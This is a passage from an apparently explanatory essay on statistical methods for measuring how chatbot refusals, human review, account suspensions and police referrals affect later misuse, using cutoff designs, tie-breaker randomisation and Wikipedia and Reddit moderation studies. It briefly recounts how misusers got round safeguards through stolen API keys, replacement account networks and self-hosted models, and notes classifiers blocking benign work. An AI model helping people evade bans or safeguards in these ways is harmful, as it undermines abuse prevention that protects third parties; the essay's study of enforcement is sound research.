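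Some of the people in Anthropic's cases also had alternatives to using Claude through their own accounts. Claude blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, and Anthropic later banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude. A developer of electronic warfare software in China ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those requests would be logged under the customers' accounts.

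People can also return to the same service with a new account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes companies that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. In a cutoff study, each replacement would look like one user leaving and another arriving.

These cases show that some determined groups keep trying after a refusal or a ban, but not how common this is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", and companies can describe only the operations they discover. If 990 of 1,000 refused people gave up and 10 switched to another model, only those 10 could become a case study. The groups in the reports also had more skill and money than most people whose prompts score near a cutoff set with a wide safety margin.

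### How many users a study needs

If most people near the cutoff are harmless, the rate of misuse that reviewers confirm may be far below 18%. Suppose it is 1.0% after an answer, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 0.8%. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule gives the number of users needed in each:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, the company needs 16p(1 − p)/δ² users on each side of the cutoff, where p is the misuse rate after an answer and δ is the size of the fall in that rate after a refusal. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, the company needs 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or 39,600 users on each side.

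With the first stage of 0.65 from the fuzzy example, a fall of 0.2 points among compliers lowers the overall rate at the cutoff by 0.13 points. The required sample therefore rises from 39,600 to about 93,700 users on each side (39,600 divided by 0.65²).

Few exchanges produce a usable case. If the system flags 0.05% of exchanges, as Cunningham and colleagues' did, and a tenth of the flagged ones score close enough to the cutoff, the company needs

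93,700 / (0.0005 × 0.10) ≈ 1.9 billion exchanges

That figure is still too low because it is based on a simple comparison of averages. Fitting a sloping line on each side of the cutoff multiplies the required sample by about four when scores are evenly spread, raising it to 375,000 users a side and 7.5 billion exchanges. A World Bank blog post, drawing on work by Schochet, gives the same multiple relative to a randomised trial. It gives 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve around the cutoff, and up to about 5 when they cluster in two groups, as safety scores may do.

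*Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* finds larger multiples, from 9 to 17, in data from four education studies. They are larger mainly because bandwidth selection leaves out cases far from the cutoff. The chatbot calculation already leaves those cases out by counting only a tenth of flagged exchanges, so also applying the larger multiples would count that loss twice.

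Robust bias-corrected intervals would require more users. In the earlier example, they raised the standard error from 1.5 to 1.9 points, and offsetting that increase would take about 60% more users. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2019) provide software that calculates the sample size for this kind of estimate, and a company could run it on data from a shadow deployment.

The calculation also assumes that every exchange comes from a different user, that users behave independently, that there are as many cases just below the cutoff as just above it, and that the classifier and the cutoff stay the same. It ignores users who leave and labelling errors. Heavy users violate the first assumption because each contributes many exchanges, most of which a company has to discard if it keeps only one first attempt per user.

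A service with 100 million exchanges a day would reach 7.5 billion in 75 days, while one with a million a day would take more than 20 years. The next table applies the same calculation to other outcomes, using invented rates. Each row gives the sample needed to detect a change of one fifth, assuming a first stage of 0.65 and sloping lines.

| Outcome within 30 days | Rate after an answer | Users needed on each side | Exchanges needed |
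|---|---|---|---|
| Another request that the classifier flags | 18% | 17,300 | 345 million |
| Leaving the service | 10% | 34,100 | 682 million |
| Misuse that reviewers confirm | 1% | 375,000 | 7.5 billion |
| An abuse report from outside the company | 0.01% | 38 million | 757 billion |

New flags and departures are common enough that a service with a few million exchanges a day could study them within a year. Only the largest services could study confirmed misuse, and reviewers would have to read the later requests of hundreds of thousands of people, or a well-chosen sample of them. Outside abuse reports are too rare to study, since even a service with 100 million exchanges a day would need about 21 years.

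Serious harms can be rare even across all of a company's users. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the second half of 2025. Few of the users responsible for that content are likely to have scored near any one cutoff beforehand. For harms this rare, researchers using a cutoff have to measure a more common behaviour, such as renewed requests on the same subject, and use other evidence to establish how often that behaviour leads to harm.

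## Cutoffs that trigger human review or account action

Some cutoffs trigger human review instead of a refusal. The chatbot answers as usual, and a reviewer later decides whether to act on the exchange. The user may never learn about the review, so it changes their behaviour mainly through the reviewer's decision.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT use for violations. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools flag a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or find a violation. For the most serious violations, OpenAI bans the user, sometimes across several accounts, and the user can appeal.

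### Which steps a jump can measure

Suppose the company behind the invented deployment stops refusing prompts and instead has reviewers read first attempts that score 0.80 or more. The reviewers can clear the user, send a warning or suspend the account. They miss some attempts above the cutoff and read a few below it that other tools flag.

| Outcome | Just below 0.80 | Just above 0.80 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
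| A reviewer reads the case | 4% | 90% | +86 points |
| The company sanctions the user | 2% | 30% | +28 points |
| The user misuses the chatbot later | 18.0% | 15.2% | −2.8 points |

If users on the two sides are otherwise alike, each jump is the effect of the flag on that outcome. To get the effect of a sanction, the analyst divides the last jump by the one above it:

−2.8 / 0.28 = −10 points

The division assumes that a review without a sanction leaves later misuse unchanged. This assumption is more plausible than the same one about a refusal, because users can't react to a review they don't know about.

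The −10 points is an average of the effects of warnings and suspensions. Suppose 20 of the 28 points are warnings and 8 are suspensions. If a warning lowers later misuse by 6 points and a suspension lowers it by 20, the total fall is 2.8 points. The total would be the same if warnings did nothing and suspensions lowered misuse by 35 points. Comparing suspended users with warned ones would not show which case is true, because reviewers suspend the users who look worse.

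Suspensions also reduce measured misuse automatically, because a closed account cannot send requests. The 35-point fall might mean only that 35% of the suspended users would have misused the chatbot again if their accounts had stayed open. The company has to look for new accounts opened by these users to find out whether they stopped trying to misuse it.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists about 35,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2025 and about 1,000 overturned bans. An analyst should still count users whose bans were overturned as sanctioned, because winning an appeal depends partly on filing one, and people who file may differ from people who don't.

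#### Using the delay

Because reviews take time, the analyst can run a placebo check. If reviewers never act within 24 hours and the user sees no sign of the flag, misuse during those 24 hours cannot depend on the flag and should not jump at the cutoff.

The delay also affects when to start counting later misuse. Counting from the date of the sanction would leave most users below the cutoff without a starting date. If reviewers decide nearly all cases within a week, the company could instead start the count for everyone seven days after the scored prompt. That count would miss any effect in the first week, but it would start at the same point for users on both sides of the cutoff.

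### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how a score cutoff affects reviewers. It covers 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. A model called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging, and a tool called RCFilters put a coloured flag beside edits that passed a cutoff. Volunteer moderators could then revert these edits, restoring the earlier version of the page.

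Yellow marked an edit as "maybe damaging", orange as "likely damaging" and red as "very likely damaging". The study used edits within 0.03 of each cutoff and counted reversals within 48 hours, leaving out edits by bots and editors who undid their own work. For each flag, it fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = α_w + α_1(s − c) + α_2(s − c)D + τD

where P is the probability of a reversal, s is the score, c is the cutoff, and D is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The term α_w allows for differences between language editions, α_1 and α_2 let the slope change at the cutoff, and τ is the jump. The table gives 95% intervals for the predicted reversal rates on English Wikipedia, with the number of edits near each cutoff across all editions.

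| Flag | Edits near the cutoff | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 14.2 million | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange | 2.3 million | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Red | 0.4 million | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The yellow flag roughly tripled the reversal rate, although moderators saw yellow flags only if they had switched them on. The red flag had the smallest effect, multiplying the odds of a reversal by about 1.5, compared with 3.4 for yellow. Edits just below the red cutoff already carried an orange flag, and moderators reverted nearly three quarters of them, so the reversal rate had less room to rise.

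The red result is also the least reliable. On some language editions, bots automatically revert edits that pass the red cutoff, so the jump there reflects the work of both bots and moderators. Huggle, another anti-vandalism tool, uses ORES scores as one input when it sorts edits by how suspicious they look. This is less of a problem, because an edit's position in the list shouldn't change abruptly at an RCFilters cutoff.

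#### Unregistered editors

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and moderators tend to distrust those who do. Moderators reverted 33.5% of edits by unregistered editors and 15.5% by registered ones just below the orange cutoff, compared with 50.2% and 44.5% just above it. The flag therefore drew attention to registered editors' edits that moderators would otherwise have let pass. The pattern was similar at the yellow cutoff, where the rate rose from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered editors and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered ones. At the red cutoff, the effect was slightly larger for unregistered editors.

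The result was the opposite for another sign of inexperience, the lack of a profile page. Registered editors without one are usually newer. At the yellow cutoff, the reversal rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for them and only from 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a profile page. The study found no clear difference between these groups at the other two cutoffs. It therefore only partly supports the idea that flags make moderators treat people more equally.

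#### Contested reversals

A flag might also make moderators careless. To test this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third editor undid a moderator's reversal. For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reversals undone this way fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. The study found no clear change at the yellow cutoff, or at any cutoff for editors without a profile page.

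These shares describe only edits that moderators reverted, and the flag changed which edits they reverted. Per 1,000 unregistered edits near the orange cutoff, moderators reverted about 335 without the flag and 502 with it. Third editors contested about 10 of the reversals without the flag and 14 of those with it. Flagged edits were therefore more likely to be reverted and have the reversal contested, even though a slightly smaller share of their reversals was contested.

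#### What the flagged editors did next

All these results concern what moderators do, so they show that a flag leads to more sanctions but not whether the sanctions work. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite earlier research in which Wikipedia contributors did better work after their edits were reversed and Reddit users broke fewer rules after their content was removed. They also cite research that found newcomers were less likely to keep contributing after a sanction.

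To estimate the effect of a flag on editors, it would be better to follow the editors on each side of the same cutoffs. Multiplying the jump in reversals by an effect from one of those studies would not give this effect, because the extra reversals involve edits that moderators would otherwise have left alone, and the editors who made them may react differently from people whose edits were obvious vandalism.

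#### Differences between communities

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, studied the same tool using about 4 million edits from 17 Wikipedia language communities. They expected flags to matter more in large communities, where moderators have more edits to check, but the effect of community size depended on the flag. Large communities tended to use the tool to find the most damaging edits, while small ones used it to find any edit that might be damaging.

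Flags also had less effect in content areas with more local editing activity, where other editors were already likely to be watching. Their effect on the gap between anonymous and registered editors varied across communities.

An AI company should expect similar variation between review teams. If separate teams handle English and Portuguese conversations, the same score may lead to a sanction more often in one language than the other. Separate estimates for each team would show this, but each would be less precise.

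### Queues and reviewers

#### A queue that moves the cutoff

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. When a review team has more cases than it can read, the cutoff in the company's policy may no longer determine who gets a review.

Suppose reviewers can read 100 cases a day and start with the highest scores. On a quiet day, 80 cases score 0.80 or more, so a case that scores 0.81 gets a review. On a busy day, 200 cases score 0.80 or more, and the reviewers get only as far down as 0.88, so a case that scores 0.81 does not get a review.

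If busy and quiet days are equally common, the jump in reviews at 0.80 falls from 86 points to about 25. It falls by more than half because most cases near the cutoff come from busy days.

The analyst can recover the comparison by measuring each score as a distance from the point where reviewers stopped that day. That point depends almost entirely on other people's scores, so a single user has little control over it. The approach works only if reviewers read cases in order of score. If they return to the unread cases the next morning, the comparison only measures the effect of earlier review relative to later review.

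Wikipedia's cutoffs also moved in response to model changes and community feedback. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to work out which cutoffs applied to each edit. An AI company would need equally good records of its queue.

#### Cases that delay one another

The methods so far assume that flagging one user doesn't affect another user's outcome. A shared review queue can break this assumption. Suppose a review lowers a user's chance of later misuse from 18% to 14%, and a blocklist sends 20% of users just below the 0.80 cutoff to the same reviewers. If the reviewers had time to read everything, the misuse rate just below the cutoff would fall to 17.2%.

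Suppose the classifier's flags fill the review queue, so nobody reads the blocklist cases. Misuse is then 18% just below the cutoff and 14% just above it. Without the classifier's flags, it would have been 17.2% on both sides. The flags therefore lowered misuse by 3.2 points above the cutoff and raised it by 0.8 points below, so the 4-point gap between the two sides overstates how much misuse they prevented.

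The 4-point jump still describes what happens to one more user who crosses the cutoff while the queue stays the same, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing the cutoff. If the queue is already full, lowering the cutoff to 0.78 would add cases without adding reviews. The company can check for this problem by recording waiting times and estimating the jump separately for days with short and long queues.

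#### Reviewers who see the score

Reviewers may judge a case differently if they can see its score. Suppose they sanction 30% of users just above the cutoff when the score is hidden. If the screen shows 0.81 and they know the cutoff is 0.80, they may treat the case as borderline and sanction only 15%. The jump in sanctions at the cutoff would fall by about half, and the effect on later misuse would probably shrink too.

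Showing reviewers the score doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, because in this example the display is part of what happens to a flagged user. The estimate describes reviews carried out with that display and would not apply after the company redesigned the screen, so the company should record what reviewers saw. A label such as "high risk" that appears only above some other score would create another cutoff, which the analyst would have to study separately.

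### Account rules that count flags

Companies also act on repeated flags. Microsoft's healthcare chatbot service blocks a user after several problematic prompts in a short period, according to its *Abuse Monitoring* guide. The organisation running the chatbot can unblock them. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

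A count of flags is a very coarse score. If the company suspends users at three flags, the nearest users below the cutoff have two, so comparing these groups has the same weakness as a comparison based on only a few severity levels.

#### Users who stop after a warning

Users can also control their number of flags much more easily than a classifier score. Suppose 1,000 users have two flags each, and the company warns them that a third will get them suspended. Of these users, 500 had no plans to send another risky request. The warning stops another 200, and the remaining 300 get a third flag and are suspended.

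Assume that suspensions have no effect because everyone simply opens a new account. Over the next 30 days, 10% of the 500 misuse the chatbot, along with 30% of the 200 and 60% of the 300. Among those who stopped at two flags, the rate is

(500 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.30) / 700 = 15.7%

Suspended users have a misuse rate of 60%, so suspensions seem to raise misuse by 44 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't count deterring 200 people as a benefit of the rule, because those people never reached the cutoff.

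A better comparison uses the score of the request that could have become the third flag. Among users with two flags, the analyst takes the first later request that scores 0.75 or more. A user whose request scores 0.79 keeps the account, while one whose request scores 0.81 loses it. Both groups have had the same warning, and unless users can control their scores precisely, the groups should be similar. Some users who scored 0.79 will get a third flag later, so the estimate is the effect of losing the account now rather than possibly later.

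This still measures only the effect of the suspension. One could estimate the effect of the warning the same way, using the score of the request that could have triggered the second flag.

#### Time windows

Most count rules have a time limit, so the time between flags can provide a finer running variable than the count. If the company suspends users who get three flags within seven days, it can compare people whose third flag came 6.9 days after their first with people whose third flag came 7.1 days after. The second group keep their accounts, but their two most recent flags still count, and one more may be enough for a suspension.

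This works only if users don't know when a flag expires. If they do, persistent users can wait until the eighth day, and a density test should show too many third flags just after the limit. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI warns it and usually gives it seven days, so the organisation has a reason and the time to change what it sends. OpenAI also says its enforcement criteria may change with usage or new models, so an analyst would need to know which rule applied on each date.

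A fixed limit on flags also catches some harmless users simply because they send many requests. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 10,000 of them in a week will get about five flags, while someone who sends 100 will probably get none. Many of the accounts just above the limit may therefore belong to busy developers, so the analyst should compare users who send similar numbers of requests.

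Some systems use more information than a count. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, severe content and repeated attempts to bypass safeguards both make a high abuse score more likely. Microsoft has also described a tool that scores each user with a weighted combination of results from several classifiers and language models. Such a score can take many more values than a count, but it still builds up over time, so a warning partway through can change it.

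### When a review leads to the police

Reviewers sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* explained that conversations about harming other people went to a small team that could ban accounts. Under the rule summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, a reviewer could also report someone who posed an imminent threat to others.

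In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for violent content. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Later that month, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company promised to reassess its detection thresholds periodically. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police made the name public. A study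 that followed only the banned account would have recorded no further use.

Because the criteria changed, the same flag could lead to a ban in one month and a police referral in another. An analyst would have to separate cases from before and after the change, even if the classifier and its cutoff stayed the same.

The decision to refer someone to the police has no published score cutoff. In an April 2026 post, OpenAI sets the standard at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and mentions structured criteria for assessing the most serious cases. If those criteria produced a score with a fixed cutoff, an analyst could in principle use it. But reviewers would assign the scores themselves, and one who wanted to call the police could raise a borderline score to meet the cutoff.

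Referrals are also too rare for a cutoff study. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or give a figure for earlier quarters. Even if a fifth of the referrals had come from users near one cutoff, that would be only about 40 people. Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common, with 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 listed on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

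After a referral, a user's later behavior also depends on what the authorities do. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody. His chatbot log from those weeks would show no misuse, but researchers could not tell from it whether he had changed his mind or had ever meant to act.

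## How far the estimate reaches, and which designs reach further

The fall of 8 percentage points in the invented deployment applies to users whose first attempt is an ambiguous request scoring about 0.80. Someone who asks outright for ransomware might score 0.99, and because the chatbot refuses everybody with that score, the company has no users who got an answer to compare them with.

When the safety margin is wide, many users near the cutoff are harmless. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, may still block benign work such as taking malware apart to study it or preparing for security certifications.

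### Casual and determined users

Suppose every user is either casual or determined. If the chatbot answers, 12% of casual users and 42% of determined ones misuse it later. Four in five users who score 0.80 are casual, which gives the familiar rate of 18%, but only one in five who score 0.95 is. A fall of 8 points at the cutoff fits either of these patterns:

| Who responds more to a refusal | Effect on casual users | Effect on determined users | Average effect at 0.80 | Average effect at 0.95 |
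|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | −10 points | 0 | −8 points | −2 points |
| Determined users | −5 points | −20 points | −8 points | −17 points |

Both patterns are plausible. A casual user may lose interest after a refusal while a determined one finds another way. In that case, a company that applied the 8 points to blatant requests would expect far too much from refusals. But a determined user's project may depend on an answer that no other tool gives, while someone who asks risky questions for fun asks another one. The company would then expect too little from refusing blatant requests.

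### Effects that never appear in the jump

Some people never try to misuse a chatbot because they have heard that it refuses. Criminologists call this general deterrence, as distinct from the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. Suppose 1,000 people a month would attempt misuse if the chatbot answered everything, but its reputation deters 700 of them. The log contains only the other 300. Comparing users just above and just below 0.80 misses the effect of reputation, because both groups have heard the same things about the chatbot. If the company dropped the cutoff, the 700 might start attempting misuse too.

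The jump in later misuse also does not measure harm from the scored request itself. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon may prevent an attack even if the user later sends just as many harmful requests, so finding no jump would be a poor reason to stop refusing.

### Reaching further with the same kind of data

#### A slightly different cutoff

If the company is thinking of lowering the cutoff to 0.78, it needs to know whether a refusal works as well there as at 0.80. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that the slopes of the two fitted lines help to answer this. In the invented deployment, later misuse rises by 0.4 points per 0.01 of score on both sides, so the gap between the lines stays at 8 points nearby. Suppose instead that it rose by only 0.2 points among refused users. Writing g₊′ and g₋′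 for the slopes just above and just below the cutoff, the effect would change by

τ′ = g₊′ − g₋′ = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 points per 0.01 of score

and its value at 0.78 would be about

−8 + (−2) × (−0.2) = −7.6 points

A fuzzy design needs a correction, because the first stage can change with the score too. If f is the refusal rate, the change in the effect on compliers is

τ′ = [(g₊′ − g₋′) − (f₊′ − f₋′) × τ] / (f₊ − f₋)

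For example, if each 0.01 of score increases the first stage by 1 percentage point and strengthens the crossing effect by 0.08 points, the formula gives zero, because a constant effect of −8 points on an additional 1% of users accounts for the whole 0.08.

If straight lines fit well, eight months of data would give a standard error of about 1.6 points at a score of 0.78, only slightly more than the 1.5 at the cutoff. At 0.85 it would be 3.3 points.

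The added premise is local policy invariance, which means that a tiny move in the cutoff does not itself change how users at a given score react. Dong and Lewbel explain how this could fail for a merit award, which may lose prestige if more students win it. Similarly, if a chatbot refuses more often, users may take each refusal less seriously. The premise seems reasonable for a move to 0.78 but not to 0.50.

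Dong and Lewbel's main example is the Adams Scholarship, which waives tuition at public colleges in Massachusetts for students whose test scores pass a threshold. An earlier study by Goodman found that qualifying led 7.6% of recipients at the threshold to choose a four-year public college over a private one. Dong and Lewbel find that this effect shrinks as scores rise, probably because stronger students can get into much better private colleges. Applying the threshold effect to all recipients would therefore overestimate how many the scholarship attracts to four-year public colleges.

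#### Users with the same history

Fitted curves are unreliable far from the cutoff. In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen (2012) studied Boston's most selective public school, which admits applicants by test scores and grades. They estimated the school's effect on maths scores for applicants 15 percentile points above its cutoff. The estimate changed sign when they replaced a quadratic curve with a cubic one.

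They therefore turned to information other than the admission score, such as earlier test results and demographic details. Their premise is that among people with the same background, the score has no further relation to the outcome:

E[Y(j) | score, background] = E[Y(j) | background], for j = 0 and 1

An analyst can then compare people far above the cutoff with people below it who have the same background. Angrist and Rokkanen used this method and found that the most selective school had little effect even on applicants who scored well above its cutoff. Applicants well below the least selective school's cutoff seemed likely to do better in English if admitted.

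In the invented deployment, the background could be a user's record of violations. Suppose 30% of refused users between 0.80 and 0.90 have previous violations. Among answered users between 0.70 and 0.80, 41% of those with violations misuse the chatbot later, compared with 11% of those without. If the score adds nothing to the record, the refused users would have had a rate of

0.30 × 41 + 0.70 × 11 = 20%

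if the chatbot had answered them. Their actual rate is 12%, so refusals lower later misuse by 8 points on average across the whole range from 0.80 to 0.90.

If the premise holds, later misuse should not rise with the score among answered users with the same record, nor among refused users with the same record. A safety score may well fail this test, because it is based on the request, which can reveal a plan that the account's history does not. The comparison also needs answered users who resemble the refused ones, and people who ask outright for ransomware may have no counterparts below 0.80.

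#### Two groups with different cutoffs

A second cutoff can supply the missing comparison. Suppose again that the cutoff is 0.80 for ordinary users and 0.90 for verified security researchers. At a score of 0.85, the chatbot refuses ordinary users but answers the researchers. The two groups differ, but the company can measure that difference at scores just below 0.80, where the chatbot answers both.

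Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, assume that this difference stays the same between the two cutoffs. If 18% of ordinary users and 5% of researchers misuse the chatbot later when both get answers just below 0.80, the difference is 13 points. If the researchers' rate at 0.85 is 7%, ordinary users would have had a rate of 20% there with an answer. With a refusal, their rate is 12%, so the effect is

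12 − (7 + 13) = −8 points

The study applies this to a Colombian student loan programme that ranked applicants by exam results, from 1 (best) to 1,000 (worst). One group needed a rank of 850 or better to qualify, and a later group needed 571 or better. At rank 650, 75.6% of the first group, who qualified, enrolled in higher education, compared with 70.6% of the second group, who did not qualify. But at rank 850, the first group's enrolment rate without the loan was 14.2 points lower than the second group's. Adjusting for this difference raises the estimated effect at rank 650 from 5 points to 19.1, with a 95% interval from 8.0 to 33.6. The estimated effect at the first group's own cutoff was 13.7 points.

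An analyst can check whether the outcome rises equally fast with the score in both groups below the lower cutoff, as Cattaneo and colleagues did. Passing this check would not prove that the same holds at higher scores. There is reason to doubt it for chatbots, because high-scoring requests from researchers may be ordinary work. If the researchers' rate stayed at 5% instead of rising to 7%, the method would estimate an effect of −6 points when the true effect was −8.

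Comparing the jumps at 0.80 and 0.90 directly would be less informative, because the two cutoffs differ in both the score and the kind of user. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* defines the effect at each cutoff only for the people who face that cutoff.

#### Rules with many inputs

A system might use two classifier scores and an account's trust level to decide whether to refuse a request. In *Algorithm is Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2021) treat any such rule as a source of near-random variation, provided the analyst knows the rule and can run it.

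For each prompt, the analyst randomly draws many nearby combinations of the inputs and records the share that the rule would refuse. For example, suppose the rule refuses when either the biology or the cybersecurity score reaches 0.80. For a prompt that scores 0.79 on biology and 0.30 on cybersecurity, the rule would refuse about 20% of draws within 0.02 of those scores. The analyst drops prompts with a share of 0% or 100%, then uses a regression to compare the remaining prompts that the rule refused with those it allowed, controlling for the share. As in the fuzzy design, the rule's decision must affect later misuse only through the refusal.

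Narita and Yata used this method to study relief funding that the US government allocated to hospitals by formula during the COVID-19 pandemic. A plain regression implied that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With their method, they found little or no effect.

For a chatbot, the method would combine evidence from every part of the boundary, including where trusted accounts have a higher cutoff. It would still exclude blatant requests if the rule always refuses them. But if the rule includes a random element, the method can use prompts well away from any boundary.

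### Randomising near the cutoff

A company can add that random element deliberately with a tie-breaker design, in which the system refuses everyone above a band of scores, answers everyone below it, and decides at random within it. The motivating examples in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) are customer loyalty programmes and scholarships, where a company or donor wants to reward the top candidates and also learn whether the reward works.

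They calculate how much precision the randomisation adds. If scores are evenly spread and Δ is the share of cases inside the band, the design is

1 + 3Δ² × (2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a plain cutoff. In the invented deployment, the analysis uses scores from 0.75 to 0.85. Randomising between 0.78 and 0.82 would make Δ equal to 0.4 and the efficiency 1.88, so the company could get the same precision in a little over four months instead of eight. It would also learn the effect throughout the band without relying on fitted lines.

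*Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) covers designs in which the chance of treatment rises with the score. Owen and Varian show that a sliding scale gains little over a flat 50% chance inside the band. Tie-breaker designs also suit filters with only a few severity levels. According to *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022), an early version from 1969 broke ties at random among people with identical scores. Requests that Microsoft's filter grades as "medium" are tied in the same way.

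The company should make one random draw per user and keep it for the whole episode. If it drew again for every prompt, a refused user could resend the same text until the model answered.

#### Is it acceptable to answer risky requests at random?

In the band above 0.80, the company would answer requests that it now refuses as too dangerous. The possible victims are third parties who never agreed to take part, and the company cannot take an answer back. Anthropic warns that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and better statistics would not justify that risk. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) faced much lower stakes in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, but they still declined to randomise which Reddit comments moderators removed, partly because they did not want to disrupt a community that worked well.

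The objection is much weaker for low-risk requests. Anthropic does not consider low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, "highly concerning", and it would prefer to allow the benign requests in its safety margin. Answering a random half of these requests would give some people help that the company already wants to give. The company could exclude biology requests and any account with previous violations.

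Another option is to put the whole band below the existing cutoff. If the invented chatbot refused a random half of first attempts between 0.75 and 0.80, nobody would get an answer that they would be refused under the current rule. This would add about 250 refusals a month, many of them to people with harmless questions. A company that has already decided to relax a classifier could also release the new version to a random half of accounts a few weeks early.

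These experiments are easier to defend because their participants are unlikely to do harm, but for the same reason the experiments reveal little about determined users. Refusals might stop somebody from writing malware even if they had no effect on students scanning public systems.

### Comparing behaviour before and after a classifier update

When a company changes a classifier, some previously refused requests start getting answers. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which greatly reduced fallbacks, affected a much broader set of requests than those scoring within a few hundredths of a cutoff.

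A simple comparison of July with September assumes that nothing else changed. That is unlikely, because the announcement told health professionals that Fable 5 would now help them more, which may have attracted new users. The retrained classifier also scores requests differently.

To handle this, the company could run both versions of the classifier on the prompts from both months. It would then follow users whose first biology prompt the old version flags and the new one allows, alongside users whose prompt both versions allow. Suppose 12% of the first group misuse the chatbot later in July, when they get a fallback, and 15% do in September, when they get a full answer. In the second group, which gets full answers throughout, the rate rises from 6% to 7%. The effect of a fallback is then

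(12 − 15) − (6 − 7) = −2 points

This comparison also requires that, without the update, the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. The company can check whether the rates moved together in the months before the update. But the update mostly ended fallbacks on benign requests, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of a fallback in dual-use fields such as virology, where Fable 5 still falls back.

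Unlike a cutoff design, a before-and-after comparison can pick up some general deterrence if the company tracks total misuse, including misuse by people who join or return after the announcement. But many other things affect the total, so a single update would be weak evidence.

### Delays before moderators act

Srinivasan and colleagues used the delay before moderators remove a comment. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users posted again in the meantime.

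Comparing a user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it is not enough, because people may calm down with time anyway. The study therefore matched each user with another whose rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer. At the moment when the first user's comment disappeared, the second user had also broken a rule but had not yet been corrected. The effect is

(after − before) for the first user − (after − before) for the second user

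Among 775 matched pairs who posted in other discussions, removing a comment reduced the chance that moderators would remove the person's next one. The result was the same for 1,139 pairs who posted again in the original discussion. The study found no convincing effect of removal on swearing, persuasiveness or engagement.

A simpler method gave more favourable results. For 2,752 removals, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the user's ten comments before the offence with the ten after the removal. After the removal, users broke fewer rules, swore less, commented more often and changed more people's minds. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the removal from the passing of whatever led the user to break a rule, such as a bad mood.

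The delay method requires that the length of the delay be unrelated to how the user would have behaved. It covers only people who posted during the delay, and these people broke more rules than other users. It measures only their next comment and excludes users who left after a removal.

Chatbot refusals are immediate, so this method cannot measure their effect. It could measure the effect of warnings or suspensions that follow a human review, and would include users whose requests scored 0.99 as well as those near the cutoff. Reviewers probably handle the worst cases first, which would violate the method's assumption about delays. The company could fix this by randomising the order in which equally urgent cases are reviewed.

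### Chance variation in the model's own refusals

Kireyev studied public chat logs using chance variation in whether the model refuses. A company could measure that variation directly by rerunning logged prompts. If the model refused a prompt in 14 of 20 reruns, the chance of refusal would be about 70%. Narita and Yata's method can use this probability as the random part of the refusal rule.

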